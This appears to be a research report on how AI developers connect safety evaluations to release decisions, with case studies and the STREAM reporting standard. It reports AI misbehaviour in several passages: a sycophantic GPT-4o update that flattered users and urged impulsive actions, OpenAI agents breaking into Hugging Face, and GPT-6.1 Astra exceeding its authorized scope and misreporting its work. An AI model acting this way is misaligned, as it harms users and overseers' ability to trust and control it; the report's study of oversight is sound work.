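Interpretation is harder to trace than scoring. OpenAI sets in advance the performance levels at which a model may have reached a capability threshold. It then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes expert red-teaming and the soundness of the tests themselves. This is reasonable because some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has one, and better elicitation might later reveal more. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In February 2026, Anthropic also found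 that ruling out one threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

An outsider can't reconstruct a holistic judgment without knowing how much weight the experts gave each piece of evidence. If they settled that in a meeting, they may not have written it down.

### Who writes, who advises and who decides

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is its own policy on severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, and Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025.

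| Developer | Who writes the assessment | Who advises | Who decides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, with no team named in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | System cards and similar reports |
| Anthropic | Internal subject experts | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, plus system cards |
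| Google DeepMind | Model and safety teams | Internal safety councils | The "appropriate" governance body | Model cards and related reports |
| Amazon | The team that runs the threshold tests | Recipients include the security chief and lawyers | Senior leadership, in a go/no-go review | Model documentation at launch |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, may recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections, but leadership can reject the advice. A rejected recommendation would be unusually good evidence because it would show that executives had considered a result and overruled the people who relied on it. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it accepts a model's remaining risks and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is close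 to a decision record, but OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments, which need not include the justification.

These procedures are changing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after its model Astra came near the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared since, but OpenAI has described new practices. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers.

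Each of those reviews could leave a dated document, which would make it easier to connect a test with a decision. However, the November post says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That may be loose wording, or some decisions may never reach the group.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, normally receive the decision afterwards, along with the report and internal feedback. However, both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors'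 models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic also commits to showing the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so many people could notice if the public version left out something important.

Each Anthropic Risk Report covers all of the company's public models as of a given date, and reports don't come out with each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for other releases a reader may have to match one report to several release decisions. In its policy, Anthropic also makes an unusual promise that when it starts using certain models internally between reports, the next report will discuss how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

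Anthropic has also moved away from fixed rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now says it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. With this change, outsiders have lost some of the best evidence that a test was decisive, which is a rule written before the result.

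Google DeepMind's framework relies on early-warning tests. If a model reaches a critical capability level, the company prepares a safety case, and it can't launch the model externally until the appropriate governance body judges the case adequate. An earlier version named three internal councils as examples. Outsiders can't tell from this wording which council would rule on a particular model.

Amazon's route is the simplest of the four. The testing team reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and review the safety evaluation report as part of the go/no-go decision. An auditor would know which document to ask for and which meeting to ask about. However, one of the main recipients runs the team that wants to launch.

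### A study that graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave quotations and reasoning to support each company's score on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

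The gap was widest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, but the best existing commitments combined would have earned 75%. So companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's commitments, without waiting for better science.

Stelling and colleagues often found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over decisions. Most companies described major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether the company had followed its own process.

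The study graded written commitments, so a company with a well-written framework would score well even if it ignored it, and careful habits would earn no credit unless they were documented. The graders checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment. The grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's recent changes. The most important finding for tracing the use of evaluations is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, and therefore hard to tell whether an evaluation result was decisive.

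### What external evaluators see

External evaluators usually become involved when the developer runs its tests, and their results join the rest of the developer's evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators receive in terms of access to the model, information about it and time to work, and proposes three access levels.

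At AL1, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, and receive minimal information about it. At AL2, they also get substantial background information and a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3, they can examine the model's internals fully, retrain it for their tests and see comprehensive information about it. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, and AL3 for cases such as a step-change in ability or a deployment decision that depends on the results.

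Evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability when they have deeper access to a model and more time to test it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments the paper considers take more than 20 working days.

None of the three access levels lets evaluators see the release decision. Charnock and colleagues discuss information about the model and its testing, such as training data, internal evaluation results and safeguards. An evaluator with AL3 access could find an ability that the developer had missed, report it, and never learn whether an executive read the report. To cover this, the scheme would need a fourth kind of access, which might range from a list of the report's recipients to the decision record.

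### The embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company could in principle follow a result to the people who decide. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. The pledges followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's July policy gives outside reviewers a more limited role, reading and commenting on Risk Reports.

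OpenAI and its assessors have published enough of their terms to compare them with Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months, to study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
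- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception and manipulation as examples of what these tests should catch.

These assignments cover training, testing and monitoring. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to "information on how evaluation results inform model release decisions". This is the most direct link yet proposed between an outside evaluator and the release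 decision. But it is only planned, and "information" could mean anything from a briefing to the original documents.

Critics say assessors currently have far less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Staff may discuss what a result means on Slack and never write it up. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

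Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi shares that view but considers the four groups credible and the work valuable, especially since, he says, nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

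Apollo's publication terms limit what it can report about OpenAI's decisions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that executives never discussed a worrying result. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, even if they never learn what the engineer said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits in public as essential to the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

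Outside reviewers with access to raw material may still be unable to analyze it all themselves. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident on site for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. A few dated pages on why OpenAI released a model would take much less time to check than its logs.

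### Why developers keep the path private

Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or preserve individuals' privacy. Developers also keep test questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Charnock and colleagues describe some technical risks of giving outside evaluators access. Evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities can sometimes infer its size and design, those who test its filters learn how to evade them, and those who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a dedicated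 liaison.

Much of this doesn't apply to a bare list of methods, which would give, for each release, the name and version of every safety test, the model version tested and the date. Developers could name a test without revealing its questions, as with DualChem. The list would also expose few trade secrets, since many tests are already public. Neutral labels and delayed publication could work for classified benchmarks, and they would also protect private tests and the timing of unreleased models.

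The security objection is stronger, because if a list showed no test for a certain kind of attack, an attacker might guess that the safeguards against it were weak. Grouping the tests by broad area of risk would hide most such gaps from attackers, but also from researchers. A developer may also be legally unable to name a classified test or one that it ran under a confidential contract, though it could still report that it had withheld an entry. Anthropic already promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public Risk Reports.

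A list that also gave each test's level of use would be more sensitive. It might show that executives saw a worrying result and went ahead, which a court could treat as evidence against the company. That risk is plausible, since California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. Anthropic doesn't list legal exposure among its grounds for redaction, but it gives any developer a motive to discuss awkward results aloud rather than write them down.

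## Which release decisions can be traced to particular evaluations?

For some releases, developers have published enough to connect the decision with test results. The six cases below run from April 2025 to autumn 2026. In most of them, the developer cited results as a reason for its decision, but no public document proves that any one result was decisive. The case that comes closest is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Sonnet 4 without the stronger safeguards it gave Claude Opus 4.

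### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review hadn't stopped the launch.

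Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The new model's results generally looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and had not been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it.

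OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, despite the unease of some testers, and later called this the wrong decision. By OpenAI's own account, the A/B test was "cited as a reason", and the testers' doubts were "considered" and overruled. Companies rarely disclose doubts that they considered and overruled. It is less clear whether the A/B test was decisive, since OpenAI doesn't mention any result that would have stopped the launch.

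The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also measure. Training therefore pushed the model towards part of what the test measured, so a model that had merely learned to please people could be expected to do well. OpenAI concludes more mildly that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

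OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update after watching early use for two days, not because of a pre-release evaluation. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so finding the fault through live use exposed many people to it.

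OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Until then, it had mostly used evaluations of hallucination (making things up) and deception to track progress, and they had not directly blocked launches. It now promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts in April could have been enough to block the launch. Only an account of a later launch that OpenAI blocked in this way would show that the promise has had an effect.

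### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released these two models together in May 2025. Its policy at the time assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined the safeguards it needed. Every earlier Anthropic model had been at ASL-2. The ASL-3 standard tightened security against model theft and added classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers for help with biological weapons. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 if a model crossed a capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

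Opus 4 was released under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Both models underwent the same tests, so comparing their results helps identify which tests could have led to the different safety levels.

In the most realistic of them, a human uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic published these results in the models' system card, along with the levels at which it had decided to worry:

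| Evaluation | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity experts | No fixed line | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

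Both models scored 17 on the knowledge questions, so those scores can't explain why the models received different safeguards. The models' results differed in the uplift trial, the virology tasks and the red-teaming.

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, the limit Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic gives the internet group's average score as 25% ± 13 percentage points, and an average of 22.5% would have put the uplift at exactly 2.8×. Still, an outsider who knew only the criterion and the score from this trial would have predicted the wrong decision.

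The results are hard to call decisive mainly because Anthropic had already made its decision, as it explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined that they were necessary. Under that plan, Opus 4 would have been placed under ASL-3 even if it had scored poorly. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start learning from its mistakes. It had already offered rewards to outsiders who could get past the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7.

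Anthropic has since described the decision more simply, as a precaution taken because improving performance on its evaluations meant it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. That fairly explains why the company kept to its plan, but the plan came before the results. The record proves only that Anthropic cited the Opus 4 results as a reason for its decision.

Earlier results may have had more influence. Anthropic expected a future model to approach the threshold partly because Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Tests on one model therefore informed the release of the next, and matching each release only with its own tests would miss this.

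Sonnet 4 is a stronger case of evaluations deciding the outcome. The advance plan covered only the most advanced model, and the policy required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic couldn't show to be far enough below the threshold. If Sonnet 4 had performed like Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to give it the stronger safeguards or break its own rule. The tests as a group were therefore probably decisive, although there is no evidence that identifies a particular test as the deciding one.

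Even for Sonnet 4, the evidence has gaps. Its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's criteria called for more evaluation. The uplift trial used an earlier checkpoint that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. The company planned further testing but didn't expect it to change the outcome.

### Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its latest model, Opus 4.6, needed more than ASL-3. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated research tasks to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they were no longer useful for this purpose, which evaluators call saturation. In one task, the model had to speed up a small program used in AI computing. It made the program run 427 times faster, exceeding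 the threshold of 300 times, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

Anthropic published these scores in the system card "for completeness" and wrote that automated evaluations played no part in ruling out the threshold. Developers rarely say so plainly that they ran and reported tests without using them for the decision the tests were built to inform. Someone who counted the tests in the card would have given them all equal weight.

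The determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with their answers to this question. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The card gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

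METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail, with access to the questions. The review came after the release and assesses Anthropic's later report on the model's risks, which relied on the same survey. METR found these weaknesses:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who saw a 45% chance had to give the same answer as one who saw a 1% chance.
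- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that it pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
- One of the five never gave a direct answer to the question, so "0 out of 16" was inaccurate.
- The survey told staff that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table holding the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

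METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Executives approved the release in February, before METR's review and the months of public use. They had a survey with no threshold set in advance. Anthropic describes the case for ruling out the danger as more tenuous than for any previous model.

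A different survey result probably would not have changed the release much, even though the survey was the main stated reason for the determination. A model over the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had prepared a report of that kind anyway, because it had promised one for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 so that it wouldn't have to depend on difficult and subjective assessments. If most of the staff had answered "already possible", Anthropic might have delayed the launch until the report was public, but its policy required no further safeguards.

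Staff judgement mattered less in biology, where Anthropic relied on uplift trials and outside experts. In one trial, people with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders looked for up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as a warning, but lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, saying this better reflected the obstacles a real user would meet. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model passed under either threshold. Because Anthropic published both thresholds, readers can see that a future model whose users averaged three failures would have triggered a warning under the old one but won't under the new one.

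The card also mentions a week of biological red-teaming by CAISSI, then called CAISI. Anthropic describes what the centre set out to assess but gives no findings, and the public record shows only that the evaluation took place.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that it was sharing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a group of organizations that included Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, and in the system card's abstract it attributes this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities".

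The abstract doesn't tie the restriction to a threshold, and Anthropic may not have had one. When it released Opus 4.6 two months earlier, its policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any safety level. Anthropic rewrote the policy later in February, but *Overview*, a third-party summary of the Mythos card, also attributes the restriction to cyber capabilities rather than to a policy requirement.

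It is harder to identify which test informed the decision. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in software. Anthropic had reported scores of about 100% and 66% on the same tests for Opus 4.6, which it released to everyone. Cybench therefore can't explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. CyberGym might, but Anthropic's earlier policy had no rule that made 66% acceptable and 83% unacceptable. The company had also warned in February that Opus 4.6 showed abilities its cyber tests didn't capture. The evidence that persuaded it in April may have come from less formal work, such as researchers observing what the model did when they let it work on real software.

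The abstract therefore shows that the model's capabilities in general were cited as a reason for withholding it. Those capabilities were very likely decisive too, since withholding a finished model was a sharp break with practice. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi could find only one precedent, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. But because the claim is about capabilities in general, a developer that wanted to copy the decision would have to work out for itself which test to run and what level of performance should lead it to withhold a model.

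### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest formal threshold for cyber capabilities in its *Preparedness Framework*. On 1 September, Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

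OpenAI cited its overall assessment of cyber risk as a reason for limiting access. The threshold existed beforehand and the restriction matched the danger, as one would expect if evaluations were decisive. That inference is less secure because the designation rests on one of OpenAI's holistic judgments, which doesn't identify the test that mattered. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, which makes it harder to establish what the rule required.

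The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is thinner but ties the decision more directly to testing. OpenAI planned to release the model in October but then shelved it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests and also fell short in how it reported its work. Both problems concern the model's tendencies, whereas the restrictions on Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Astra all concerned capabilities.

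The change of plan suggests that the test results were decisive, but perhaps only because OpenAI's agents had already breached Hugging Face. That breach gave the company reason to be more cautious, particularly about agents that exceed their authority. The same scores might not have stopped a launch in June, so this one case isn't enough to infer a fixed standard.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access and a long safety report. Restricted access doesn't by itself reveal a safety concern, since a company may also start with a few customers because it is short of computing power or wants feedback. If Google states in the report that the model met required launch thresholds, it is in effect citing the evaluation results as a reason for release. To judge whether a result was decisive, a reader would also need the thresholds, their dates and the scores.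 Without these, a reader can't tell whether the model passed easily or barely, or whether Google set a threshold before testing or adjusted it afterwards.

### Why explained decisions are a biased sample

Nearly all these cases involve a restriction, a withdrawal or a shelved launch, largely because developers explain such decisions but seldom write more than a sentence about an ordinary release. Anthropic introduces the release of Opus 4.6 with the words "Informed by the testing described in this system card". The card goes on to give the details, but the phrase alone would not show that executives had considered any particular test, since a company could truthfully write it after only glancing at the results.

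If a developer explains only some of its decisions, a count of how often tests were decisive can be far off. Suppose one makes 40 releases and its tests are decisive in ten. In two, a bad result leads to a restriction, which the developer explains in full. In the other eight, a good result persuades doubtful executives to go ahead, but the developer publishes only a routine statement that doesn't explain this. An observer who looks only at explained decisions will find that tests were decisive in two out of two. One who assumes tests didn't decide the unexplained releases will count two out of 40, or 5%. The true share is 25%, which neither can calculate from what the developer has published.

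The GPT-4o update was nearly one of the unexplained releases. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update proactively and said little about it in the release notes. If users hadn't complained, outsiders would probably never have learned that some testers had doubts. Testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a fair assessment of their judgement would have to include those cases.

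The sample also favours developers that publish more. Three of the six cases are Anthropic's, partly because its system cards have a section on how the company reached its release decision. This could make Anthropic look better than its competitors at using evaluations when it is only better at describing them. Publishing more can also make Anthropic look worse. METR could criticize the staff survey because Anthropic had disclosed that the survey existed, whereas a developer that relied on an executive's intuition would have given reviewers nothing to examine.

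Even a full explanation may leave out the real motive. A developer that keeps a model from the public might be short of computing power or might want to reward important customers, and safety would be a more flattering reason to give. Readers can check the stated reason against what the developer does once it no longer applies. Anthropic later released another powerful model in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic widened access once it could block the dangerous uses, as a company would if misuse had been its real concern in April. A shortage of computing power would not explain why the two forms have different safeguards, though it could still have affected the timing.

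A developer's explanation for a release decision also deserves more trust when the explanation or the decision hurts the developer. OpenAI gained little from admitting that it had overruled its own testers. Withholding Mythos Preview presumably cost Anthropic revenue, although it also publicized how powerful the model was. Most releases come with a statement that the model passed its tests and is therefore on sale, but making that statement has no downside for the developer.

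### The six decisions and the five levels of use

The entries below are based on public evidence, and "probably" marks an inference that no document confirms. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra have separate rows because OpenAI made a separate decision about each.

| Decision | Run | Reported | Considered | Cited as a reason | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update: launch, then withdrawal | Yes | Yes, after the withdrawal | Yes, including testers' doubts | A/B test, for the launch | Not shown; live use prompted the withdrawal |
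| Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a group of tests | Probably not, because the plan came first |
| Claude Opus 4.6: release under ASL-3 | Yes | Yes, except CAISSI's findings | Yes | Staff survey, uplift trials and red-teaming | Probably not for the survey |
| Claude Mythos Preview: partners only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capabilities in general | Probably, but no single test |
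| GPT-6 Astra: limited cyber access | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Critical" designation | Possibly, but no single test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: release shelved | Yes | Through the press | Yes, according to the press | Yes, according to the press | Probably |
| Gemini 4 Argon: restricted initial access | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Open without the thresholds and scores |

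## What do safety reports leave out, and why?

Outsiders usually learn about a release decision from the developer's safety report. Some recent laws set minimum requirements for these reports, but otherwise the developer chooses what to include. To judge what is missing, a reader needs a list of what a complete report would contain. The most detailed list so far covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities.

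### The STREAM standard

The list comes from *STREAM (ChemBio): A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which has 28 criteria in six categories. The three lead authors each drafted criteria based on gaps they had noticed in published reports. They then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

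| Category | Criteria | What the report has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and kind of attack the test bears on; scores that would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions; the origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how consistently |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version tested; the safeguards switched on; the methods used to bring out the model's abilities |
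| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; their uncertainty; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, and how |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information must be in the report itself, so the developer gets no credit if the experts' scores are only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Developers may leave out dangerous details without penalty if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms this in the report.

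STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a detailed account of a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. They also left human uplift studies and red-teaming for later versions of STREAM. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a wider checklist that also covers who the testers were, what resources they had and who reviewed their work.

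### From results to conclusions

Five of the six categories describe the test and its results. The sixth, interpretation, covers what the developer did with the results, so it bears most directly on whether an evaluation informed a release.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit | Level of use it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | The risk conclusion and its effect on the developer's actions | How much each test and other source of evidence contributed | Cited as a reason |
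| Refutation | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance | Decisive |
| Forecast | How performance may improve over the next three to six months | The grounds for the forecast, and when a model may reach a threshold | None directly, though it may affect the next release |
| Time | Some indication of how long the staff had to interpret results before release | A rough figure | Considered |
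| Disagreement | Whether notable doubts or disputes arose | What they were and how the developer dealt with them | Considered |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with invented text. In the example for refutation, an imaginary developer tells the British and US government institutes in advance what would put its model in a higher risk tier. At least three of five conditions must hold. The conditions include a score above the experts' average on two or more benchmarks, an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices, and red-teamers getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. If the developer then reports that two conditions held, readers know that one more would have changed the conclusion. This is about the best evidence a public report could give that an evaluation was decisive.

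Dates can show whether anyone had time to consider the results. In the timing example, testing ends by 23 December, the testing team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the model goes on sale on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some real releases, staff had only hours or days.

In the example of disagreement, three members of an eight-person safety team object to the risk rating, each for a different reason. An outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one. The chief executive and the head of safety keep the rating but move the next round of tests earlier. That change suggests they took the objections into account, which a statement that they "considered all views" would not.

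A report could get a perfect score in this category by fully setting out its conclusions, the conditions that would refute them and any disputes, even if the tests came too late to affect the developer's decision. STREAM doesn't require a developer to say when it made that decision. Anthropic, for example, decided to give Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before it had the model's test results.

McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 commitment to publish its reasoning for a deployment and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". This would fill the gap if OpenAI kept to it strictly.

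### Three reports measured against the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared before STREAM did, so the companies could not have written them with the standard in mind.

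For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle differences, by majority vote if necessary. Only one did the first grading of the Gemini report. The researchers sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. All three also worked on STREAM itself. This helps them apply the criteria as intended, but it means nobody independent has checked whether the criteria are right.

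| Report | Benchmark | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
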